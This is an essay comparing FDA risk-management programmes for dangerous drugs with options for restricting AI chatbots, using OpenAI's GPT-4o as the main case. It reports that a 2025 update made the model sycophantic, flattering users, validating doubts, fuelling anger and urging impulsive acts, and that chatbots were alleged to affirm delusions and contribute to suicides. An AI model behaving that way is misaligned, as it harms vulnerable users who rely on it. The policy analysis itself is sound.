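# Middle options between withdrawal and open release for AI with serious risks to some users

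## Background: how regulators keep dangerous but useful drugs available

Some medicines help most people who take them but gravely injure a few, and doctors often cannot tell in advance who will be injured. A regulator can withdraw such a medicine, which deprives everyone it helps, or leave it on sale with a warning, which may not protect the people it injures. A middle option is to keep the drug available on conditions. In the United States, the main legal form of this is the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require of a manufacturer in addition to the drug's label. AI chatbots now present a similar dilemma, because many people use them without trouble but some families and doctors link them to suicide, delusion and dependence.

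FDA's introductory *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* uses Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting injection for adults with schizophrenia, as its worked example. The injection can cause heavy sedation, delirium or coma, and in clinical studies these reactions came within three hours. FDA puts the risk below 1 per cent, but it recurs with every injection, even after many without a reaction. If each injection carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a reaction (an invented figure), a patient on fortnightly injections would face a yearly risk of 1 − 0.999<sup>26</sup>, or about 2.6 per cent.

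FDA had the manufacturer restrict the drug to certified facilities that could watch every patient for at least three hours and treat any reaction, instead of trying to identify the vulnerable patients. The great majority of patients therefore turn out not to have needed the wait. The arrangement is practicable because the harm appears quickly, while the patient is still with staff who can treat it. Many other harms, from drugs or anything else, appear later or where no such staff are present.

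### What "safe" means in drug law

Under US drug law, a drug is considered safe if its clinical benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018). A drug can therefore be safe in this sense without being harmless. *The Limits of Risk and the Concept of the REMS*, a chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reproduces FDA guidance that ties this balance to "the intended population and use". The balance also depends on what other treatments are available. A risk that patients and doctors would accept when nothing else works may be too high once a gentler treatment exists.

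FDA can call a drug safe even when it carries serious risks, as its approval of iberdomide in August 2026 illustrates. Iberdomide treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and belongs to the same family as thalidomide. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that, in the trial behind the approval, 41 per cent of patients on a combination that included iberdomide had a complete response with no cancer left that a sensitive test could find, compared with 21 per cent on the comparison treatment. Ten patients in the iberdomide group, 4.9 per cent, had fatal adverse effects. That figure alone does not establish that iberdomide killed them, since they were seriously ill and took other drugs alongside it. The drug also carries a risk of severe birth defects, so pregnant patients must not take it, even though FDA considers it safe for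 one group of adults with myeloma.

The same drug can need a safety programme for one disease and not for another. According to FDA's *Background Materials for REMS Standardization and Evaluation Public Meeting*, in 2013 clinicians and facilities needed certification under the programme for a class of anaemia drugs only if they wanted to give them to cancer patients, because the risk was specific to that use. The drugs could be prescribed for other patients in the ordinary way.

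### The ladder of measures

Every approved drug in the United States has a label, the official prescribing information, which lists its uses, doses, warnings and side effects. For more serious dangers, the FDA can require a boxed warning, a short statement inside a black border at the top of the label. Slatko (2015), an FDA doctor writing for family physicians in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, judges that most drugs need nothing beyond the label.

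The next tool is the Medication Guide, a plain-language handout that patients receive with the drug. Only a small number of these guides are part of a REMS, according to FDA's *What's in a REMS?*; the rest accompany drugs under ordinary rules. FDA can also require the manufacturer to carry out a communication plan, usually letters to doctors and pharmacists, sometimes with notices in medical journals. Most of the letters go out once, when FDA first approves the programme. They alert clinicians to the danger and to the programme's existence but do not teach safe use in detail.

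All of these measures inform people but leave the decision to them, so a doctor who never opened the letter can still prescribe. By contrast, required training and prescriber certification prevent doctors who have not completed them from prescribing the drug, at least where the pharmacy checks. Restricted distribution also controls supply, so that only certified pharmacies, clinics or hospitals can obtain the drug. In closed-loop distribution, the strictest version, a pharmacy releases the drug only when the prescriber, pharmacy and patient are all on the programme's register and someone has shown that the conditions for safe use are met. The most restrictive measure is product withdrawal, which ends supply for everyone.

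RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* quotes Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, as saying that a REMS is needed when ordinary labelling and ordinary reporting of side effects "won't do the job". Regulators can impose several measures at once instead of escalating step by step. Iberdomide, for example, came to market with both a boxed warning and restricted distribution. Regulators can also adjust a REMS later, which RAPS notes is easier than withdrawing a product. It cites a commentator who saw this as the programme's great strength because it gave regulators options between keeping a drug on the market and removing it.

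### The statute and its tests

Manufacturers ran restricted programmes before Congress created the REMS; the one for clozapine, an antipsychotic, dates from 1989. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 established the REMS by adding section 505-1 to the main US drug law, effective March 2008. That section, *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* in the U.S. Code, lets FDA require a programme when it determines that one is necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer drafts the programme and FDA reviews it. FDA can require one at approval, or years later if new safety information emerges, in which case the manufacturer normally has 120 days to submit a proposal.

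In deciding whether a new drug needs a REMS, FDA must consider six factors:

- the estimated number of people likely to use the drug
- the seriousness of the disease
- the expected benefit
- the expected or actual length of treatment
- the seriousness of the known or potential harms, and how often the same harms occur anyway in the people likely to use the drug
- whether the drug is a new molecular entity, broadly an active ingredient that FDA has not approved before

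The background rate in the fifth factor matters more than its place in the list suggests. People with schizophrenia, for example, have a raised risk of suicide whatever they take, so a count of suicides among users of an antipsychotic means little until regulators compare it with the number expected without the drug. The statute has no rule for weighing or combining the factors, so two careful officials could look at the same facts and disagree.

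FDA must meet a stricter test to require the strictest parts of a REMS, the elements to assure safe use. The drug must be effective and have a specific serious risk that appears on its label. "Serious" covers death, immediate danger of death, hospital admission, lasting or significant incapacity and birth defects, along with events that may need medical intervention to prevent one of these. FDA must determine that it could approve the drug only with the elements in place, or would withdraw it without them. If the drug first came to market without such elements, FDA must also find that milder measures, such as a Medication Guide or a communication plan, are not enough. By law, FDA may therefore use these elements only as an alternative to keeping a drug from everyone, not as an extra precaution for a drug it would leave on sale without them.

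Section 505-1 provides for six elements, and FDA can require any combination. The examples below follow those that FDA gives.

| Element to assure safe use | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescribers have particular training, experience or certification | A doctor takes the programme's training and agrees to counsel each patient about the risk |
| Pharmacies, practitioners or facilities that dispense the drug hold certification | A pharmacy trains its staff and sets up a way to check that the prescriber has certification |
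| Dispensing happens only in certain health care settings | Patients receive the drug where staff and supplies for treating a reaction are on site |
| Dispensing requires evidence of a safe-use condition | A patient who could be pregnant has a negative test before receiving a drug that causes birth defects |
| Each patient undergoes monitoring | Patients have regular eye tests while they take a drug that can damage sight |
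| Each patient joins a registry | The programme follows patients during treatment and in some cases after it |

A safe-use condition is a fact that someone must show before the patient receives the drug, such as a negative pregnancy test. Monitoring takes place after treatment starts, as with eye tests that look for damage the drug may already have begun to cause. Most of the elements do little alone. A registry without a pharmacy check records what happened to patients but doesn't prevent anyone from getting the drug. A pharmacist can hardly verify a prescriber's training unless the programme keeps a list of who has completed it.

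Congress also set limits on these controls. They must be proportionate to the specific risk and must not unduly burden patients' access, especially for people who have life-threatening diseases, live far from care or have functional limitations. As far as practicable, they should match the controls on other drugs with similar risks and fit the systems that pharmacies already use. FDA must publish an explanation of how a control will reduce the risk within 30 days of imposing it. The manufacturer must assess the programme against each of its goals by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year. FDA can drop the later assessments if it finds that the risks are adequately controlled.

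FDA can order changes to these programmes at any time, including changes that make them less burdensome. On 23 November 2026 it told the makers of thalidomide and two related drugs to modify their programmes, in part by allowing some pregnancy tests at home. OncLive reports that the change makes their rules consistent with those for iberdomide. The required frequency of testing is unchanged.

### How many programmes there are

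The FDA has approved more than 300 Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) since 2008, according to its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard*. Most have ended. *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025) reports that 73 were active on 15 January 2025, of which 69 included elements to assure safe use. The total was about the same a decade earlier, but in practice the REMS has since become a tool for imposing conditions. In late 2014, by Slatko's figures, about 75 programmes were active and 36 of them consisted only of letters, websites and fact sheets.

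The January 2025 figure shows the scale but is no longer an exact count. FDA has since dropped the clozapine programme and added one for iberdomide. In June 2025 it also ended the requirements for a group of cell therapies for cancer because it decided that labelling and existing ways of communicating the risk were enough, according to *Gastrointestinal toxicity of targeted cancer therapies in the United States*. Pharma Now's *FDA Removes ERA Embryofetal Toxicity REMS Requirements* (2026) describes the end of birth-defect programmes for four drugs of another class after two decades of data on pregnancies. FDA can evidently lift a restriction when the evidence changes, although two decades is a long time for patients to live with one that may no longer have been needed. Nor does keeping a programme in place prove that it works. Toyserkani and colleagues acknowledge concerns about the effectiveness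 of REMS and about the quality of the data that manufacturers submit to evaluate them.

The European Union's counterpart is called additional risk minimisation measures. These go beyond the label and package leaflet, and include controlled access programmes and educational material for doctors and patients. The European Medicines Agency requires a risk management plan with every application, according to *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation*, whereas the FDA requires a REMS only for certain drugs.

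### The same problem with chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI service that a company offers for many uses and does not sell as a treatment. People use these chatbots to write, program, study and look things up, and some also confide in them. A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, or that a company designs for that purpose. A general-purpose chatbot can become a companion chatbot through the way a person uses it.

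The serious harms alleged to users are suicide, delusion and dependence. In the United States, families have sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character.AI, which offers role-playing chatbots, alleging that conversations with the chatbots contributed to their children's deaths. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew over long exchanges in which a chatbot affirmed them. Other people rely on a chatbot so heavily that they withdraw from friends or cannot easily stop using it. How often these harms occur, and how often the chatbot causes them, is much harder to establish, because people already in distress may turn to chatbots most.

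A ban would take a useful service from many people to protect a small share of them, and users who find a chatbot helpful have little reason to accept it. The ban might not protect even that small share, if they moved to another product with weaker safeguards. Bereaved families have little reason to accept unrestricted supply, because the company knows that some users will be in danger and offers them at most a warning, which a person in crisis may be unable to heed.

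FDA's options between withdrawal and unrestricted sale are attractive, but they depend on conditions that a general-purpose chatbot lacks. FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a stated group and use, after trials that measure the benefit. A chatbot has no stated use, and someone may use the same account to ask about taxes and to discuss thoughts of suicide. Most elements to assure safe use also rely on prescribers or pharmacists, and a chatbot reaches its users without either. However, a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user at once and examine conversations as they happen, whereas a drug manufacturer cannot change tablets it has already sold or watch how people use them.

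Open release means this kind of unrestricted supply, in which anyone who wants the product can get it. The term is easy to confuse with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine its output, and a developer who publishes them lets other people download the model and run it on their own machines. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the general public but keeps the weights of its leading models private, so ChatGPT is an open release without open weights. A clinic could also use a model with public weights to build a service for its own patients only, though anyone else could still download the same model. The difference matters for every measure that depends on controlling supply. A company that hosts its own chatbot can check a user's age, switch off a feature or close an account, but a developer who has published the weights can't do this for copies that other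 people run.

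## Choosing between withdrawal, restriction and open release

In November 2000, FDA and Glaxo Wellcome discussed whether to restrict or withdraw alosetron (brand name Lotronex), a new bowel drug that had injured dozens of patients. The company withdrew it. Patients campaigned for its return, and in June 2002 FDA allowed it back under conditions. The drug had gone from ordinary prescription sale to withdrawal to restricted sale in little more than two years, and the injury figures from before and after allow a rough comparison. Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, later followed the same path. OpenAI faced a similar choice over GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that some users loved and others blamed for serious harm, but it published far less evidence.

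### Why alosetron left the market and came back

Alosetron treats irritable bowel syndrome in women whose main symptom is diarrhoea. Its two serious risks are ischaemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the intestine, and constipation severe enough to obstruct or rupture the bowel. Four cases of colitis occurred in trials before approval, all mild to moderate and reversible once the patient stopped the drug. The more serious outcomes appeared only after the FDA approved alosetron in February 2000 and many more people took it.

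FDA first tried milder measures with Lotronex. In the summer of 2000 it updated the label, required a Medication Guide and had the company write to doctors and pharmacists, but reports of serious cases kept arriving. By 10 November the agency had reviewed 70 serious cases, of which 10 had led to surgery and three to death (FDA, 2000). Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, called it difficult to weigh benefit against risk because many users had come to no harm (*Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock*, 2000). FDA offered restricted distribution as an alternative to withdrawal, but Glaxo Wellcome declined, which shows that a regulator's middle option also needs a company willing to run it.

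The patients who protested had few alternatives. Severe irritable bowel syndrome can cause frequent strong pain and loss of bowel control, and FDA accepted that other treatments might not give enough relief. AccessWDUN's *FDA panel considers patients' pleas to bring back risky bowel drug* (2002) describes an Atlanta architect who went from pharmacy to pharmacy to stockpile the drug when he heard of the withdrawal, then travelled to an FDA hearing after his supply ran out. *Bowel drug to go back on market* reports that others wrote letters, telephoned and testified. The company reopened talks and applied in December 2001 to sell the drug again.

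FDA (2002) counted 84 cases of ischaemic colitis and 113 of serious complications of constipation by March 2002. These cases included 45 operations and four deaths. The total had nearly tripled since November 2000 even though sales had stopped, presumably because many injuries are reported long after they happen. An official who judges a product on its first few months of reports is likely to see only part of the harm.

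FDA nevertheless approved the drug's return for a much smaller group: women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant disease whom conventional treatment had failed. Less than 5 per cent of cases of the syndrome count as severe. Narrowing the use in this way leaves the drug as dangerous as before but raises the average benefit among those who take it. The rest of the programme, which began with the relaunch in November 2002, worked as follows:

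- A doctor who wanted to prescribe enrolled with the company and signed an undertaking.
- The doctor gave each patient the Medication Guide and answered questions, and the two then completed a written agreement.
- The doctor put a programme sticker on every prescription, refills included. The undertaking that GlaxoSmithKline, the merged company, drew up also ruled out prescribing by telephone, fax or computer.
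- The doctor agreed to report serious adverse events to the company or to FDA.

Not everyone thought this was enough. Moynihan's *Alosetron* (2002) reported that senior members of FDA's advisory committee were warning of more deaths. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the drug had too little benefit to justify any programme. In *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, he told FDA's advisers in 2004 that in one trial it had relieved pain barely more than a placebo. A later study, *Randomised clinical trial*, enrolled only women with severe disease and found gains in quality of life and daily activity. Both findings can be right, since people with worse symptoms have more to gain, but Wolfe's objection applies to any restricted programme, because there is no reason to keep a product available if it does little good for anyone.

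### What happened to use and injuries

Use of the drug collapsed under the restricted programme. Wolfe put the number of patients at about 275,000 in the roughly nine months of sales before withdrawal, and cited a company estimate of 9,365 for the programme's first year or so. FDA had intended a large fall, but GlaxoSmithKline told the agency that use was low even for the narrower group and that the programme might be keeping eligible patients away. Lewis, a doctor with ties to a later seller of the drug, suggested that the paperwork also made prescribers nervous about legal liability. The figures don't show how many patients the programme rightly excluded and how many needed the drug but gave up.

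Some doctors also prescribed the drug without enrolling. According to The Pink Sheet's *GSK Lotronex* (2004), 5,053 doctors had enrolled by the end of 2003, but in any month about a fifth of those who prescribed the drug had not. The company wrote to these doctors, and about three-quarters of them then enrolled or stopped prescribing, but other unenrolled doctors began prescribing. The evidence on patients was better. In *A patient follow-up survey programme for alosetron* (2006), Miller, Bennett and colleagues followed 4,803 volunteers and found that 90 per cent met the full clinical criteria. These patients may well have been more careful than others, since they had volunteered to answer questionnaires every few months.

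The number of injuries fell, but the rate per user did not clearly fall. Wolfe compared eight reports of colitis among the 9,365 new patients (0.85 per 1,000) with 85 among the earlier 275,000 (0.31 per 1,000) and concluded that the programme had failed. Enrolled doctors had promised to report every serious case and the company was surveying patients, so some of the rise probably reflects better reporting. A larger study, *Ischemic colitis and complications of constipation associated with the use of alosetron* (2010), covered 29,072 patients up to June 2008. Per 1,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year), it found 0.95 cases of colitis and 0.36 cases of constipation complications, rates similar to those before the withdrawal. *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety* (Tong, Nicandro and colleagues, 2013) found that the colitis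 rate remained stable at about 1 per 1,000 through 2011, while complications of constipation became rarer.

Outcomes did improve. Among the cases that the 2010 study judged probable or possible, nobody died or needed surgery or a transfusion, and the patients recovered once they stopped the drug. If each of the study's 203,939 prescriptions lasted a month, the reported rates imply roughly 16 cases of colitis and six of constipation complications. Had surgery been as common among them as among the cases the FDA counted in 2002, there would have been about four operations. The absence of any is encouraging and fits the idea that patients who knew the warning signs stopped in time. But doctors may have reported mainly the worst cases in 2000, which would make the earlier outcomes look worse than they were. Wolfe also mentioned a patient who had exploratory surgery early in the programme, a case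 the 2010 study must have classified differently.

Reported rates probably miss most mild cases. Wolfe noted that in one trial checking systematically for colitis, 10 of 1,819 women on alosetron (5.5 per 1,000) developed it within 24 weeks.

FDA kept some parts of the programme after the evidence no longer supported them. According to FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*, the programme became a formal REMS in 2010, still with compulsory training and stickers. In 2016 FDA made the training voluntary and dropped the stickers. Fewer prescribers then completed the training, but those whom the manufacturers surveyed still understood the risks, and FDA saw no change in the frequency or severity of injuries. FDA later ended the programme, in 2023 according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*, but kept the boxed warning and the Medication Guide. Perhaps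 the stickers had never done much, or perhaps doctors had learned the risks by 2016 and few patients were taking the drug by then. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because FDA removed the controls for everyone at once.

### GPT-4o: an update, a removal and a return

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model for the next 15 months. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too quick to flatter and agree with users). OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could endanger users' mental health.

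Developers train such a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like those that score well. OpenAI says the April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a harsher account from the New York Times, in which an internal team warned of sycophancy and managers overrode the warning because engagement mattered more. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag the problem.

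OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April and finished in about a day. But *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, describes that version as still sycophantic.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The press was already reporting on users with delusions, but OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade. Users protested at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within days he promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage when deciding how long to keep it (Willison, 2025). By 12 August every paying user could choose it again.

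In a question-and-answer session that October, Altman said that some users really loved GPT-4o but that it was causing some users harm they did not want. He promised to keep it for paying adults, at least for the time being. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January.

OpenAI (2026) said it was withdrawing GPT-4o mainly because newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not list harm as a reason. However, The Wall Street Journal's sources said that officials had described the model's potential for harm in internal meetings as difficult to contain, and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. Both accounts may be true. The Journal also reported that a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users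 who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A support group, the Human Line Project, had collected about 300 cases of delusion linked to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o.

None of these figures is a rate. FDA's count of alosetron injuries had a known definition and could be compared with an estimated number of users, and outside advisers debated it in public before the drug returned to the market. The 300 cases come from people who sought out a support group. GPT-4o was the default model in the world's best-known chatbot for most of the period, so it would appear in most such cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. OpenAI could presumably have estimated how often conversations with each model turned dangerous, but it published no such comparison when it retired GPT-4o.

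Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the 0.1 per cent at about 100,000 people, while the Journal estimated that it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage also understates demand, because free users couldn't choose the model and paying users had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat. Restrictions themselves cause some of the low use that follows them, as happened with alosetron.

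GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT was not a complete withdrawal either. Business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it stayed available through the API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. Some users used the API to build their own replacements. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, records that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, which left them with an older version from November 2024.

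### Was paid access a safety restriction?

From August 2025 to February 2026, GPT-4o was neither withdrawn nor open to everyone, because only paying ChatGPT users could choose it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* gives the price as $20 a month for Plus or $200 for Pro. The fee reduced the number of people exposed, but it has no connection with a person's risk of suicide or delusion. It may even select for people at higher risk, since those most willing to pay for one particular model when a newer one is free are likely to include those most attached to it.

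OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's style. It did not describe the fee as a safeguard. The alosetron programme defined who should get the drug, had doctors discuss a specific danger with patients, and collected reports of injury. Requiring payment for GPT-4o did none of this. It gave existing customers time to adjust and kept subscribers content, which are reasonable aims but do not reduce risk.

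In September 2025 OpenAI also announced that it could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. This had a better claim to be a safety measure because it responded to what a person was saying, so it at least aimed at the danger. Wu lists it among the complaints of GPT-4o's defenders. Its value depends on how well the system recognises dangerous conversations and whether the second model handles them better.

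*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models on 14 scripted emotional conversations, each run five times per model. An AI system scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.7 to 8.8. Crisis detection rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, and the gap was widest in the most serious moments. Early in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse at avoiding unsuitable advice, scoring 9.3 against GPT-4o's 9.7. Because the conversations were scripted and GPT-5-mini is a small model, not the one most GPT-4o subscribers moved to, the results can't establish how many people the change protected. They do suggest that moving users to a newer model can lower one risk and raise another.

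### What people lose when a chatbot goes

Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. A marketer in Arizona told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist in England feared that removing it could lead to suicides. Such accounts show what some users believe the model did for them, but not how common these experiences are or whether another chatbot would have helped as much.

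Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest on the social network X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13 per cent described dependence on it for work; 6 per cent did both. Lai also tested whether posts that complained of lost choice were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of users' rights, and concludes that the forced change was a key catalyst in turning individual grievances into a collective protest, though the analysis can show only an association. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people post under a protest hashtag because they are upset, so the percentages cannot be applied to ChatGPT's users as a whole. Wu later gathered 61,846 posts, up to March 2026, and found that the complaints had widened from losing the model to how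 OpenAI manages changes in general.

The broadest evidence comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which identified 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company shut down, altered or restricted an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, the researchers collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from the products' own Reddit communities, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They measured how much of the language expressed distress and used three unrelated communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to allow for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking rose immediately after the changes. The rise was larger when the change cut off more of the relationship and, on several measures, when the company gave users less help with the transition.

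These results are limited because, except for complete shutdowns, Do and colleagues counted a change only if users had visibly objected, so their sample leans towards painful changes. A community's posts can also become more distressed because people who were already distressed post more, even if nobody feels worse. Nor does more talk of suicide show that suicides increased. The finding still matters for anyone designing a restriction, because half of the 30 changes were responses to safety concerns, regulation or other outside rules. A measure meant to protect vulnerable users may hurt some of them when it takes effect.

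Some of that harm looks avoidable. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people who were cut off suddenly. The benefit was clearest among the most attached. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice in August 2025, then gave about two weeks' notice before removing it again in 2026. Giving notice was better, but two weeks is a short time to replace something a person relies on every night.

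### How much good the chatbots do

Withdrawing a product deprives users only of the benefit it gave them, so the choice also depends on evidence of benefit. The best evidence comes from chatbots that researchers built as treatments. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a trial of one, Therabot, in 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Participants either used the chatbot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, depression symptoms fell by about half on average in the Therabot group, clearly more than in the waiting-list group. Keeman and Keeman cite an earlier trial in which Woebot, an older automated therapy chatbot, reduced depression symptoms in young adults.

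A waiting list is a weak comparison, since people who know they are getting no treatment may improve less than they otherwise would. More importantly, Therabot was used under close supervision. Its developers trained it for therapy, the researchers chose who took part, and staff read the exchanges and stepped in when something went wrong. The result supports a middle option, a supervised service for selected patients. It provides little evidence about the open release of a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people use alone.

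The evidence on ordinary use is mixed. Do and colleagues' review of earlier work cites studies in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness under some conditions, and a longer experiment in which heavier use was associated with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the second finding does not show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. For a product like GPT-4o, both the average benefit and the rate of harm are uncertain, and the people who gain most may resemble those at greatest risk.

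### A comparison per user

Suppose a product gives its users an average benefit *b*, a share *h* of them suffer a grave harm because of it, and each such harm offsets *s* units of benefit. Open release is then worth *b* − *hs* per user.

A restricted programme prevents a share *e* of the harms and excludes a share *x* of the users. Of those excluded, a share *m* move to a substitute, which harms them at rate *k*. Counting everyone who would have used the product under open release, the programme is worth

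(1 − *x*)*b* − (1 − *e*)*hs* − *xmks*.

Subtracting the value of open release leaves a simple test. Restriction is better when

*ehs* > *xb* + *xmks*.

The comparison sets the harm the programme prevents against the benefit that excluded users lose and the harm that some of them encounter elsewhere.

This example uses invented figures: *b* = 0.2, *h* = 0.0001 (one user in 10,000), *s* = 1,000, *e* = 0.5, *m* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.0002, which makes the substitute twice as dangerous as the original. One grave harm then cancels the average benefit of 5,000 users. A programme that excludes 10 per cent of users prevents harm worth 0.05 and causes losses of 0.03, so it is better than open release. If it excludes 20 per cent and prevents no more harm, the losses rise to 0.06 and open release is better. The two options are equal when the programme excludes about 17 per cent of users.

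| Option | Benefit to users | Harm from the product | Harm from substitutes | Net value per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Restriction, 10% excluded | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Restriction, 20% excluded | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Withdrawal does worst here because everyone loses the benefit and half of them move to something more dangerous. If the original harmed four users in 10,000, however, withdrawal would do better than open release (−0.10 against −0.20), though the programme that excludes 10 per cent would still do better than both, at −0.03. The ranking also depends on the substitute. If excluded users moved to a product half as dangerous as the original, instead of twice as dangerous, the programme that excludes 20 per cent would do better than open release. A company that retires one model and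 offers a safer one has some control over which substitute people use, though it can't stop them from going elsewhere.

The formula treats all users as average, but the alosetron programme tried to exclude women with milder disease, who had less to gain. If the 20 per cent excluded in the example would have gained only a quarter of the average benefit, the benefit lost by excluding them falls from 0.06 to 0.03, and restriction is clearly the better choice. A fee, by contrast, keeps whoever is willing and able to pay. The choice of whom to exclude also affects harm, because a programme that happens to exclude the people at greatest risk prevents far more of it than one that excludes people at random.

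The calculation leaves out several effects on users. Excluded users may get some good from the substitute, which would make restriction look better, but they may also suffer from losing the product. In the 10 per cent example, if losing the product hurts each excluded person as much as having it would have helped, the programme loses its whole advantage over open release. The remaining users face burdens too, such as extra visits for a stickered prescription or the loss of privacy when a company checks their age or reads their conversations. *h* must include only the harms that the product causes, which nobody has yet measured for GPT-4o.

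Adding everything up also hides who bears the harm. Five thousand people who each find a chatbot pleasant do not obviously outweigh one death, and whoever chooses *s* has already decided whether they do. Consent matters too. A woman who took alosetron after 2002 had a severe illness and had agreed to the risks after a doctor explained them. A teenager who asked ChatGPT for help with homework and ended up confiding in it had agreed to nothing comparable, and neither had the person whom a ChatGPT user killed.

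## Defining the harm and finding the users at risk

A programme that treats some users differently from others needs a defined harm, a plausible way for the product to cause it, and a measurable marker that separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. For natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, doctors knew the harm and suspected the cause within months of approval, but finding a useful marker took several more years. Researchers have no comparable marker for chatbot users and have not agreed on how to define chatbot-related delusion or dependence.

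### Natalizumab and the antibody test

The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004, and the manufacturer withdrew it in February 2005 after three patients in clinical trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually causes death or severe disability. People quickly suspected the drug after only three cases because PML is rare and occurs almost only in people with weakened immune systems, and natalizumab acts on the immune system.

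Biogen's *Physician Information and Management Guidelines for Patients With Multiple Sclerosis Receiving TYSABRI* (2025) describes how the drug, natalizumab, may cause the brain infection PML. The JC virus, which causes PML, usually infects people in childhood and then stays in the kidneys without making them ill. Natalizumab lets fewer immune cells into the nervous system, which may leave too few there to stop the virus from multiplying. It may also cause more cells that could carry the virus to leave the bone marrow.

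Studies had found the drug about twice as effective as other medicines at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*, and FDA's advisers voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring it back. The trials suggested about one case of PML per 1,000 patients over roughly 18 months of treatment. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis* gives a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, which is wide because there were so few cases.

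FDA allowed the drug back in June 2006 without a way to tell which patients would fall ill. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* told patients that "No one can predict who will get PML." The programme therefore covered everyone. Only registered prescribers, infusion centres and pharmacies could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Each patient had a brain scan before treatment and an assessment after three months, after six months and every six months after that. FDA's advisers had wanted this follow-up partly to find out why the infection occurred. FDAnews reported that FDA acknowledged some patients would still die.

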